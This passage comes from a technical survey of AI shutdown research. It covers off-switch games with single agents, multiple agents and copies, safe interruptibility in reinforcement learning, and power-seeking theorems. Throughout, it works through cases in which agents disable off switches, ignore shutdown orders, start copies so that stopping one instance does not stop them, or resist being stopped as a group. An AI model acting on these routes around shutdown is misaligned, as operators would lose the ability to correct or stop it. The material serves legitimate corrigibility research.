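In the earlier example, where the action is worth 10 or −20, suppose the human makes the wrong decision one time in ten. If the agent is 80% sure that the action is good, waiting has an expected value of 6.8, which is still more than acting. If it is 99% sure, waiting is worth about 8.9 and acting 9.7, so it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

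In their model of human error, the human approves an action worth u with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)). When β is close to 0, the human almost never errs, and when β is very large, the human approves an action with probability close to 1/2, whether it is good or bad. With β = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 3 about 95% of the time, so mistakes are most common when little is at stake. The agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

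Agrawal and colleagues worked out exactly when this agent defers. Suppose μ is positive, so that acting beats switching off. Waiting differs from acting only when the human blocks the action, so the value of waiting minus the value of acting is

−E[u / (1 + e^(u/β))].

The proof splits 1/(1 + e^(u/β)) into two factors, e^(−u/2β) and 1/(e^(u/2β) + e^(−u/2β)). Multiplying the normal curve by the first factor shifts it to the left by σ²/2β and rescales it. The second factor is the same for u and −u, so positive and negative values of u cancel exactly when the shifted curve is centred on zero. That happens when μ = σ²/2β. For negative μ the argument is the mirror image, with switching off in place of acting. The agent therefore waits if and only if

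|μ| ≤ σ²/2β.

With σ = β = 1, the agent waits as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. If σ falls to 0.5, the range shrinks to −0.125 to 0.125.

Other models of belief and error lead to similar conclusions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human signals a preference and the agent estimates utilities from it. In this model, an agent with no uncertainty will disable its switch if the human is boundedly rational.

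Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants defers more but produces less value, and that the loss is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from.

### Repeated play, wrong models and private information

With several rounds, an agent may learn too little from an order to shut down. Suppose it has ten rounds and two possible jobs, and the human responds to its first proposal by ordering it to shut down. The agent learns that the first job is bad, but the second might still be good. If it can ignore the order, it does better by staying on and proposing the second job. Giving the human a third reply, "not this one", removes the problem, because a rational human would then order a shutdown only if neither job was worth doing.

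The agent's model of what the human wants also has to be right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines an agent with a bug in its reward function, using a generalised version of the framework behind the off-switch game. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on a preference that only the human knows, and a safe action is worth 1. One time in ten, the agent has a sign error that turns −50 into +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, and ignores an order to shut down, because its faulty reward function rates both possible results above the alternatives. The human loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so on average having the agent is worse than having no agent.

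If the designers hard-code the agent to obey shutdown orders, the human can get an average of 0.9, as long as the agent can't avoid situations where the human can give the order. Carey concludes that the off-switch theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". Copies make this worse, because a hundred copies of the faulty agent would all have the same sign error, so none could check the others.

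Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In their example, an agent writes code to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the agent knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

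| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the human does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average of 1. The pair does better if the agent asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, since running legacy code is worth 1 on average and can't do much harm. The human then knows the code is modern whenever the agent asks, and the average rises to 1.75. The best agent therefore acts without asking a perfectly rational human half the time.

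Always waiting is optimal again if the agent knows nothing useful that the human doesn't, or if it can tell the human everything it has observed. But Garber and colleagues construct cases in which partly closing this gap, by giving the human more information or letting the two exchange a limited message, makes the best agent defer less often. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on this version of the game to give a guarantee that covers many steps.

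### Several agents and one human

Agrawal and colleagues give each of two agents its own action. The result is worth u₁ if only the first agent acts, u₂ if only the second does, and f(u₁, u₂) if both do. The agents choose simultaneously whether to act, wait or switch off. The human then chooses among the combinations the agents have left open. If the first acts and the second waits, the human can pick u₁ or f(u₁, u₂). If both wait, the human can pick u₁, u₂, f(u₁, u₂) or 0. Everyone receives the same payoff, but the agents may hold different beliefs about what it will be.

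Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when every other agent has switched off. Here "corrigible" refers only to the choice to wait. A group counts as corrigible only if all its members are willing to wait in every equilibrium.

The original result still holds when other agents are acting, provided the human never errs. Agrawal and colleagues show that when the payoffs are certain and the human is perfectly rational, waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off, whatever the other agent does and whatever f is, because waiting adds to the human's options and a rational human picks the best one. This holds for every pair of values u₁ and u₂, so it also holds on average for uncertain agents.

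*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had already reported a similar result in a narrower setting. One agent defends a computer network and can ask a human for advice, while an adversary attacks without knowing that the human exists. The human sees the attack before advising. If the human is fully rational and on the defender's side, any uncertainty about which move is better gives the defender a reason to ask, however many adversaries there are. If the human answers at random, asking is never better than acting without asking.

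In these models, other agents can therefore undermine deference only because the human makes errors. How much they undermine it depends on how the agents' actions combine.

### When deference adds up

The simplest case is additive, with f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂. If the second agent acts and the first waits, the human chooses between u₂ and u₁ + u₂. Under the model of human error, adding u₂ to both options leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor e^(u₂/β) cancels. The human therefore approves the first agent's action with the same probability as if the second agent didn't exist.

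If both agents wait, the human has four options, and their probabilities factor into two separate decisions. Each agent contributes the same as it would alone, so agents who have additive payoffs and would wait alone also wait together. The theorem holds for any number of agents and any beliefs with finite averages. If each agent strictly prefers waiting when alone, everyone waiting is the only equilibrium without randomisation.

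For other ways of combining actions, Agrawal and colleagues derive what they call the marginal contribution principle. Suppose again that the second agent will act. The first agent's choice then affects only the difference it makes,

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂.

The first agent waits if and only if it would wait in the single-agent game with z in place of u. For a normally distributed belief about z, this means the absolute value of the mean is at most the variance divided by 2β.

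Even a small departure from additivity can change whether an agent waits. Suppose acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, and σ = β = 1. An agent with μ = 0.4 waits when alone, since 0.4 is below 0.5. If the other agent acts, z has a mean of 0.55, which is above 0.5, so the first agent acts too. More generally, Agrawal and colleagues' non-compositionality theorem states that for some combinations of payoffs and beliefs, every agent is individually corrigible, yet mutual waiting is not the unique equilibrium. They report such failures with several other payoff functions, including the maximum and minimum of the two values.

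### Two advertising campaigns

In their advertising example, the firm splits its budget 40/60 between the two agents' campaigns if both run, so the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. With σ = β = 1, each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if run alone and the other's to be worth −0.48. Each cell below gives the first agent's expected payoff, then the second's.

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
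|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent has switched off, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48). If both plan to wait, the first agent does slightly better by acting (0.41) than by waiting (0.39). Once the first agent acts, the second also prefers acting (0.10) to waiting (0.03). The first then has no reason to go back to waiting, which would give it −0.18 instead of −0.10. Both acting is the only equilibrium without randomisation, though each agent expects less from it than from both waiting.

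An agent that waits gives the human manager the option of running only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The marginal contribution principle leads to the same result. If the second agent acts, the first contributes 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Under the first agent's beliefs, this contribution has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. With that variance, the first agent would wait only if the mean were at most 0.16, so it does not wait.

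The margins in this example are small, and the agents are already close to acting alone. The principle suggests that the first agent acts when the second does mainly because they disagree about the campaigns' expected values. If both agents expected 0.48 from each campaign, the first agent's contribution would have a mean of zero, and it would wait even if the second acted.

In the other special case that Dable-Heath and colleagues study, two agents each choose between two actions or ask a human. The agents share the same beliefs about which of two games they are playing. If, in both games, each agent has a best action regardless of what the other does, the agents ask a more rational human more often, as one would expect. But if one of the games is like rock-paper-scissors, where the best action always depends on the other agent's, then for some beliefs an agent becomes less inclined to ask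 as the human becomes more rational.

### Exact copies

Copies with the same information agree on what an action is worth, so the conflict in the campaign example can't arise, but they can still stop deferring to the human. Agrawal and colleagues don't analyse copies, and the calculations that follow are illustrations based on their principle.

Suppose two copies hold the same belief about an uncertain value u. If only one acts, the result is worth u, and if both act, it is worth k × u. When k = 2, the second copy adds as much as the first. When k is between 1 and 2, their work partly overlaps, as when both search the same archive.

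If one copy acts, the other's contribution is (k − 1)u. Its mean is (k − 1)μ and its variance is (k − 1)²σ². Putting these into the threshold and dividing both sides by |k − 1| shows that the other copy waits if and only if

|μ| ≤ |k − 1|σ²/2β.

Let μ = 0.4 and σ = β = 1. A single copy waits, because 0.4 is below its threshold of 0.5. With k = 1.5, a copy that expects the other to act has a threshold of only 0.25, so it acts too. The threshold is lower because overlap halves the difference that the copy's choice makes. The human makes more mistakes when less is at stake, so asking is less useful.

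The effect grows with the number of copies if each new copy adds less than the last. Suppose m copies acting together produce √m × u. A copy that expects 99 others to act would add only about 0.05u, so its threshold is about 0.025, and it will ask the human only if it is almost exactly undecided.

With k = 2, the payoffs are additive and the threshold is 0.5, the same as for one agent. With k = 3, the copies achieve more together than separately and the threshold rises to 1, so each is more willing to wait. With k = 0.5, the copies interfere with each other, so one with μ = 0.4 that expects the other to act switches itself off instead of waiting. This counts as a failure of corrigibility under Agrawal and colleagues' definition, but an operator might not mind it.

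### Would linked choices restore deference?

The threshold for copies assumes that one copy takes the other's action as given. But exact copies with the same information will probably make the same choice, and a copy might take that into account. Causal and evidential decision theory differ on whether it should. A copy that does so compares the payoff when both wait with the payoff when both act. The table shows the shared payoff for k = 1.5 and μ = 0.4.

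| | Other acts | Other waits | Other switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy acts | 0.600 | 0.568 | 0.400 |
| Copy waits | 0.568 | 0.613 | 0.434 |
| Copy switches off | 0.400 | 0.434 | 0 |

Without randomisation, there are two equilibria, one where both copies wait and one where both act. Copies that take each other's behaviour as given could settle on either. Copies that choose as one would wait, since waiting gives 0.613 and acting gives 0.600. Linked choices therefore secure deference here, but by a margin of only 0.013.

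If μ rises to 0.45, both acting is worth 0.675 and both waiting is worth 0.662. Copies that choose as one will now act, although either would still wait if it were alone. Copies that choose separately might be safer, because neither gains by acting if it expects the other to wait, so both waiting remains an equilibrium. With these payoffs, copies with linked choices defer up to a μ of about 0.42, compared with 0.5 for a single agent.

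The link doesn't achieve more because the human still receives two requests. An error-prone human who gets two separate requests will often approve just one, which wastes part of the benefit when u is positive and does harm when u is negative. If the copies submit a single joint request, the human chooses between 0 and 1.5u. The pair is then one agent in the original game, and it waits if |μ| ≤ kσ²/2β, a threshold of 0.75 here. With μ = 0.4, the joint request is worth about 0.75, well above the 0.600 from both acting. The single-agent theorem can therefore be repaired for copies, provided that they submit a joint request and neither can act without the other.

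Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that, at the extreme, the agent in their game could represent "the sum total of all AI systems". The calculation shows that this interpretation requires the systems to put one decision to the human. Sharing a goal and a belief, or even making the same choice, isn't enough.

Training may not lead copies to the better equilibrium. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) study teams whose members share a payoff and a strategy, as copies of one program do. They prove that if no small change to the shared strategy would help, no single member can gain by changing its own strategy, however large the change. Suppose one member could gain by switching to some action. If all members became slightly more likely to take that action, the most likely change would be that exactly one switched,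 so this small change would help the team.

In the table, this description fits the case where both copies wait and the case where both act. If training starts with copies that usually act, making them all slightly more likely to wait lowers their payoff from 0.600 towards 0.568. Gradual training would therefore keep them acting. Retraining one copy wouldn't help either. Emmons and colleagues point out that improving on such a strategy requires changing at least two members at once.

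Their second theorem is more favourable to waiting. In most games of this kind, a shared strategy without randomising also withstands small, uncoordinated changes by several members, whereas a randomised one doesn't. So two copies that have settled on waiting should keep to it even if each occasionally slips.

Linked choices are unlikely to help in the campaign example, even though both agents expect much more from both waiting (0.39 and 0.40) than from both acting (−0.10 and 0.10), because one agent's decision to wait is poor evidence that the other will. The agents have opposite beliefs, and each knows what the other believes. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational agents who start from the same beliefs can't disagree in this way once their conclusions are common knowledge, so these two agents are not copies in the relevant sense. A binding agreement to wait would serve them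 better, but the game doesn't allow one.

### What the model leaves out

The agents in these games can't create more agents. If an agent can start a copy that acts without asking, it can leave its own off switch working and still deprive the human of most of the switch's benefit. With additive payoffs, the original agent continues to wait for approval of its own action. But the human's refusal prevents only that action, and the copy still causes its share of the harm.

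The off-switch game is somewhat more reassuring here than utility indifference, because an agent in the game wants its copy to ask for the same reason that it asks. With additive payoffs, μ = 0.4 and σ = β = 1, a copy that asks is worth 0.434 and a copy that acts without asking is worth 0.4. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.034 to make the copy ask, while an indifferent agent would give up nothing. The incentive is small, though, and it disappears once the original agent is confident enough to act without asking.

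Agrawal and colleagues also leave out communication. They suggest that an agent that moves first could show it is willing to wait, and that agents could agree on the better equilibrium, though they might also mislead one another. Communication between copies also reduces their uncertainty. Suppose each copy starts with a variance of 1 and makes one observation of u with an error variance of 1. A copy that uses only its own observation ends with a variance of 1/2 and a threshold of 0.25. If ten copies pool their observations, the variance falls to 1/11 and the threshold to about 0.045. Copies that share what they learn, or never forget it, will stop asking sooner. That may be fine if their model of the human is right, but no amount of pooling would correct the sign error in Carey's example.

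The model also assumes that the human can easily handle many agents. With ten agents waiting, the human must choose among 1,024 combinations, yet the model uses the same β as for one agent. In practice, people who receive more requests probably make more mistakes, which would lower the threshold for every agent. Asking also takes up the human's time. Garber and colleagues note that Freedman and Gleave (2022) showed that the main off-switch results require free feedback. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses part of this problem by setting aside uncertainty about preferences and focusing on when to use scarce human oversight.

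Several overseers create a further difficulty. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an illustration, outside their formal model, in which two nations' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for their governments, each side gets 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, its side gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system would wait if the other were off. When both are on, both waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both acting. Which one occurs depends on what each system expects of the other, and developers who make cautious assumptions about a rival may well expect its system to act. Neither government can fix this by supervising its own system more carefully, because that system's reason to act comes from the other system, which the government can't switch off.

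## Can agents that learn together be interrupted without learning to avoid it?

In the off-switch game, the agent works out what to do from a model of the human. Many agents instead learn by trial and error, and they usually lose reward when someone stops them partway through a task. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. These interruptions make going outside less rewarding than the designers intended, so the robot may learn to stay indoors. Other agents might learn to disable the button that stops them.

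A learning agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change which policy it learns to treat as best. Policy documents use "interruptibility" more broadly. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it means that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent can't tamper with the mechanism. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the mechanism works and ask what the agent learns from being interrupted.

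### Interrupting a single learner

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its environment. A function I determines whether an interruption should start, given the history so far. An interruption policy specifies what the agent does during the interruption, such as standing still. Once an interruption is triggered, the agent complies with probability θ. The agent is safely interruptible if, for any I and any interruption policy, θ can rise to 1 over time while the agent's own policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

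Their example has two states and a discount factor of 0.5, so each step of delay halves a reward's value. In the first state, action b pays 0.9 and the agent stays there, while action a pays 1 and leads to the second state. In the second state, a pays 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which pays 0. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always choosing b is worth 1.8. If interruptions occur at least half the time in the second state, moving there from the first is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account will therefore stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.

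Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the total reward from taking an action in a state and then carrying on. After each step, with reward r and new state s′, they move the relevant entry towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q-value in s′)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes in s′)

Suppose the agent enters the second state and an interruption forces it to take b. Q-learning still uses the value of a, the best action there, so its estimate for entering the state approaches 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Sarsa uses the value of b, so its estimate falls below 1.8 and the agent learns to avoid the second state. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with Safe-Sarsa, which draws the next action in the target from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption forces a different one.

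The guarantee also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, while its rate of random exploration, ε, falls to zero. Interruptions that always succeed could prevent this, so θ has to rise slowly. If n is the number of visits to a state, one suitable choice is ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The chance that the agent explores without interruption is then at least cc′/n, and these chances sum to infinity over all visits. With c′ = 1, an agent that has visited a state 10,000 times still ignores 1% of the interruptions there, which may be acceptable for a warehouse robot but less so for an emergency stop.

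An agent that learns as if nobody will interrupt it won't prepare for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong note that operators who stop a robot every night at 2 a.m. would want it to leave its work in good order first, and that this may require a completely different solution.

### Which algorithms ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy could be made safely interruptible. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended the analysis to any process that changes an agent's actions before they take effect. They found that how an algorithm responds to these changes depends on what it optimises. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa similar to Safe-Sarsa ignore the changes. Ordinary Sarsa takes future changes into account, and evolution strategies, which keep whichever policies earn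 the most reward, take all changes into account.

In one experiment, a supervisor could stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. The two algorithms that ignore interruptions left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. In another experiment, a supervisor tested the agent's policy in simulation before letting it act. The evolution strategy learned to do the task as intended in the simulation but exploit a flaw in the reward in reality.

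Ignoring interruptions can be harmful when the agent itself causes the change in its behaviour. In a third environment, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. The algorithms that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if the designers represented drunkenness as part of the environment. By the same reasoning, Q-learning could learn to avoid shutdown if its description of the world included being switched off. Hudson similarly objects that Orseau and Armstrong's approach requires a set of states that leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signal. In Hudson's extended version of the off-switch environment, agents were supposed to accept shutdown through one channel and disable another. Standard actor-critic training, which learns a policy alongside estimates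 of its value, almost never produced this behaviour.

For language models, "safely interruptible" has acquired a different meaning. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, treat suggestions from another agent as interruptions, so a safely interruptible collaborator uses good suggestions and resists misleading ones. Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents to ignore interruptions, but in this setting that is a defect. Nath and Krishnaswamy prove that standard preference training generally falls short of the best policy here because it doesn't account for how suggestions change the collaborator's actions.

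### Two cars on a narrow road

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars that keep learning as they drive. Adam is in the front car, and Bob is in the car behind, which has no room to overtake. Each car earns reward for speed and loses some for getting too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob never touches his controls.

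Suppose, for illustration, that Bob's car earns a reward of 1 for each stretch of road at full speed, or 0.4 if Adam brakes, and loses 0.2 for following closely. Adam brakes half the time when he has room.

| Bob's car | Adam doesn't brake | Adam brakes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its distance | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Follows closely | 0.8 | never happens | 0.8 |

Without interruptions, Bob's car would keep its distance and earn a reward of 1, but with Adam's interruptions it learns to follow closely. When snow falls and Adam needs to slow down, his override still works, but he can't brake safely because Bob's car is too close.

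Orseau and Armstrong's definition is hard to apply here because the best policy for Bob's car depends on what Adam's car does, and learners that adapt to each other may never settle down. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by what happens at each step of learning. It has two conditions:

- θ can rise to 1 while the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often.
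- Given the agents' current Q-values, the state and the action, the probabilities of each possible update don't depend on θ.

This is a weaker guarantee. Interruptions can still make some situations more common than others, and if the agents could settle into several patterns of behaviour, that may influence which one they settle into.

### Seeing what the other agents did

A joint action learner keeps a Q-value for every combination of the agents' actions. Bob's car would have one entry for keeping its distance while Adam's car drives on (1) and another for keeping its distance while Adam's car brakes (0.4). If Adam's car brakes more often, the second entry is updated more often, but the correct value of either entry doesn't change. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint action learners satisfy the definition if they explore enough and use a learning rule, such as Q-learning, that doesn't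 itself depend on θ. Interruptions affect only which actions the agents take. Once the actions are known, the reward and the next state don't depend on whether a human or the car chose them.

The car still has to choose an action using these entries. If it predicts that Adam will brake half the time and averages the entries accordingly, it gets 0.7 for keeping its distance and follows closely after all. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that anticipating other agents' strategies makes the choice depend on interruptions again. They say the definition should then cover everything the policy uses, including such predictions.

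Independent learners record only their own actions, either because they can't see the others' or because a table of all the combinations would be too large. Bob's car then has a single entry for keeping its distance, which drifts towards 0.7. To prove that independent Q-learners fail, El Mhamdi and colleagues use a game in which two agents choose 0 or 1 and each earn 1 if they match. Interruptions push the first agent towards 0 and the second towards 1, which is also the action the second agent currently rates highest. When the first agent plays 0, it earns the reward only if the second is exploring, picks 0 and isn't interrupted, which has probability (ε/2)(1 − θ). With ε = 0.2, this is 10% without interruptions and 1% when θ is 0.9. The first agent's estimate for playing 0 therefore depends on how often the second is interrupted.

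The fix is to signal every agent at the end of any step in which one was interrupted, and have all of them discard that step. Bob's car then learns only from steps where Adam didn't brake, so its estimate for keeping its distance returns to 1. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners satisfy dynamic safe interruptibility with this change.

Discarding interrupted steps works only if the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on how the step turns out. Suppose an operator takes over whenever a car starts to skid, and the log marks that step as interrupted. Discarding these steps removes every skid from the training data, so the cars learn that they never skid. El Mhamdi and colleagues exclude such cases by having the interruption decided before the agents act.

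### Copies that pool their experience

The papers on safe interruptibility don't analyse copies, so the cases here are illustrations. Suppose many copies of a program work on separate tasks and train on one shared log. If each entry records the state, the action taken, the reward and the next state, Q-learning makes the same update whichever copy the entry came from, and whether or not someone interrupted that copy. Orseau and Armstrong's result therefore still holds when the copies share data. With ordinary Sarsa, interrupting one copy would teach all of them to avoid the situation in which it was interrupted, even those nobody has interrupted.

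The log has to record the action that was carried out, not the one the copy intended. In the two-state example, if interruptions force b half the time but the log always records a, the immediate reward for a in the second state will look like 0.5 instead of 1.

Copies that affect one another's results face the same problem as the cars. If they learn independently, they need a signal that shows when any of them is interrupted, and discarding those steps may lose a lot of data. If operators interrupt each copy in 1% of steps, independently of the others, 100 copies keep 37% of their steps and 1,000 copies keep about 0.004%. A less wasteful rule would discard a step only for the copies that the interrupted one could have affected, but someone would have to work out which copies those are.

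These theorems also assume that agents store their estimates in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work and warn that a network may overfit to the situations that interruptions put agents in. They suggest training more often on experience from periods when nobody had interrupted the agents for a long time.

### When the record of interruptions is lost

A lone Q-learner doesn't need to know that anyone interrupted it, so its guarantee survives the loss of that information, provided that it can still see the full state. Independent learners do need the information. Suppose Bob's car loses a fraction q of the signals that Adam has braked and keeps those steps as if they were normal. Its estimate for keeping its distance is then

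(0.5 × 1 + 0.5q × 0.4) / (0.5 + 0.5q).

This falls below 0.8, the value of following closely, when q is more than one half. The repair therefore still works with some forgetting here, but only because the penalty for following closely is fairly large. A reliable log outside the agent would be enough, so the agent doesn't need perfect recall. Joint action learners don't need the signal, but a joint action learner that forgets what the other agents did becomes an independent learner.

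An agent that can't see the full state relies on memory, which an interruption can also disturb. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone that uses memory to avoid other aircraft. A supervisor sometimes took over the steering and then handed it back. Wiping the drone's memory at the handover led to more collisions. It worked better to tell the drone whether someone else had chosen the last action and which action the drone itself had proposed. The best design reduced collisions after the handover by 74%.

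This helps the drone resume its task safely, but it doesn't prevent the drone from learning to avoid interruptions. Conrad and colleagues don't train the policy directly on actions the supervisor replaced, but their value estimates still include what happened during interruptions, as in ordinary Sarsa. Interruptions came at random times during training, so the drone couldn't have avoided them. If a supervisor had interrupted in response to what the drone was doing, the drone might have learned to avoid situations that prompted a takeover.

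### When the number of learners changes

El Mhamdi and colleagues fix the number of agents, m, in the definition of their game. A joint action learner's table grows with m, doubling in size with every extra agent if each agent has two actions. If a new copy of an agent starts up and nobody expands the table, each entry averages over the copy's actions, including those it takes when interrupted. The result for joint action learners then fails for the same reason it fails for independent learners.

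The number of agents also affects how quickly θ can rise. One of the paper's two schedules sets ε = c/n^(1/m) and θ = 1 − c′/n^(1/m). The proof needs all m agents to explore at once without interruption. Under this schedule, the guaranteed chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/n², which is too fast for the proof to work. Replacing 1/m with 1/(2m) fixes this and gives Orseau and Armstrong's square root when m = 1. This correction is not in the paper, whose other schedule, based on log t, doesn't have the problem. Under the corrected schedule with both constants equal to 1, each of ten learners would still ignore 63% of interruptions after 10,000 visits to a state, compared with 1% for a lone learner. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that their rates allow for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and that faster rates may work in practice.

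For independent learners, the interruption signal also has to cover every new agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracking all the sub-processes that agents start or delegate to others, so that overseers can interrupt the whole computation. If the tracking misses a copy, interrupting that copy will affect what the other agents learn.

Safe interruptibility removes one reason for an agent to make copies. In the server example, the program started a copy because its expected utility was 9 with the copy and 5 without. A Q-learner that treats a shutdown as a forced action values working alone at 10, so it doesn't start one. But if a copy would raise the total to 12, the Q-learner starts it whether or not anyone can interrupt it. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, acknowledge a similar gap in their own design, which hands control to a trusted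 mentor when the agent's expected reward falls too low. By then, the agent might already have built a successor without this safeguard, and the mentor may be unable to stop that successor.

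## Do power-seeking theorems hold for agents with copies and rivals?

Designers would have to build utility indifference, POST or safe interruptibility into an agent. The power-seeking theorems are about agents without any such design, and they suggest that most goals an agent could have would give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Their proofs describe one agent, but the informal worry behind them often involves many. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) takes AI takeover seriously partly because an AI could run copies of itself on thousands of hosts and ensure that a copy always exists somewhere. Adding even one copy to the theorems changes their predictions.

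### How POWER is calculated

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward at s, and V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward an agent could collect starting from s. E averages over a range of possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already at s and can't change that reward. The factor at the front turns the discounted total into an average per step, so the result stays finite as γ approaches 1. In a terminal state with reward r, for example, the future rewards add up to γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor gives r.

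With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose any of n states to stay in has a POWER of n/(n + 1), which is 3/4 for three states and 5/6 for five.

An action that leads to more POWER isn't always optimal. In a small environment Turner and colleagues construct, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. But when rewards are random, going north is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions. POWER is an average over reward functions, so large gains on a minority of them can raise it.

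### Counting reward functions

Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by taking a reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among states. An action tends to be optimal if, for every starting reward function, at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the alternative.

Suppose a patient agent will end up permanently in one of four outcomes: shutdown, A, B or C. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 10, 9, 8 and 0 to these outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them. In the other 18, A, B or C gets it, so the agent avoids shutdown.

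The general proof works by swapping rewards. If shutdown is the best outcome under some assignment of rewards, swapping its reward with A's makes A the best outcome, and swapping it with B's or C's does the same for B or C. No two of these swaps produce the same assignment, so each assignment in which shutdown is best has three partners of its own in which A, B or C is best.

Turner and colleagues cover longer routes by recording how often each policy visits each state, giving less weight to later visits. Suppose one action makes a set of these records possible, and a second action makes the same set possible after some states swap labels, perhaps along with extra records. If the agent can reach the states involved only through these two actions, the second tends to be optimal. Turner and colleagues conclude that, for agents that maximise long-run average reward, most reward functions favour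 avoiding shutdown when there are several other states to settle in.

### A copy changes the environment

These swaps change the rewards but not the transitions. In their Pac-Man example, Turner and colleagues explicitly fix the game's dynamics and vary the reward. Keeping the transitions fixed is harmless if nothing else in the environment depends on the agent's reward function. But a copy shares that reward function, so a swap also changes the copy's behaviour, which is part of the transitions. Turner and colleagues don't discuss this problem, and the calculations that follow are illustrations.

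Suppose a copy of the agent is already running on another machine, where it can shut itself down or bring about A, B or C on its own. Rewards depend only on the final outcome, and the shutdown outcome now means that both instances have stopped. A currently has the highest reward, so if the original stops, the copy brings about A.

The original never gains by carrying on in any of the 24 assignments, because if it stops, the copy will bring about whichever of A, B and C is worth most. A modeller who treats the copy's choice of A as a fixed fact about the environment would conclude that stopping always leads to A, while carrying on leaves all three available. They would then wrongly count 16 assignments in which the original does better to carry on, namely those in which B or C is worth more than A.

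If resisting shutdown also lowers the original's reward by 0.5, the original prefers to stop in all 24 assignments, compared with six when it has no copy. The theorem therefore fails for a single instance with a copy that can take over.

A modeller can repair the proof for the group by treating the instances as one planner that chooses a joint action, with one move for each instance. The transitions then depend only on the joint action and the outside world, so swapping rewards no longer changes them. In 18 of the 24 assignments, the group does worse if everything stops. The pressure to avoid shutdown now applies to the group rather than to each instance, so operators could stop either process without resistance but might have trouble stopping both. In the same 18 assignments, an agent that expects to be stopped has a reason to start a copy first.

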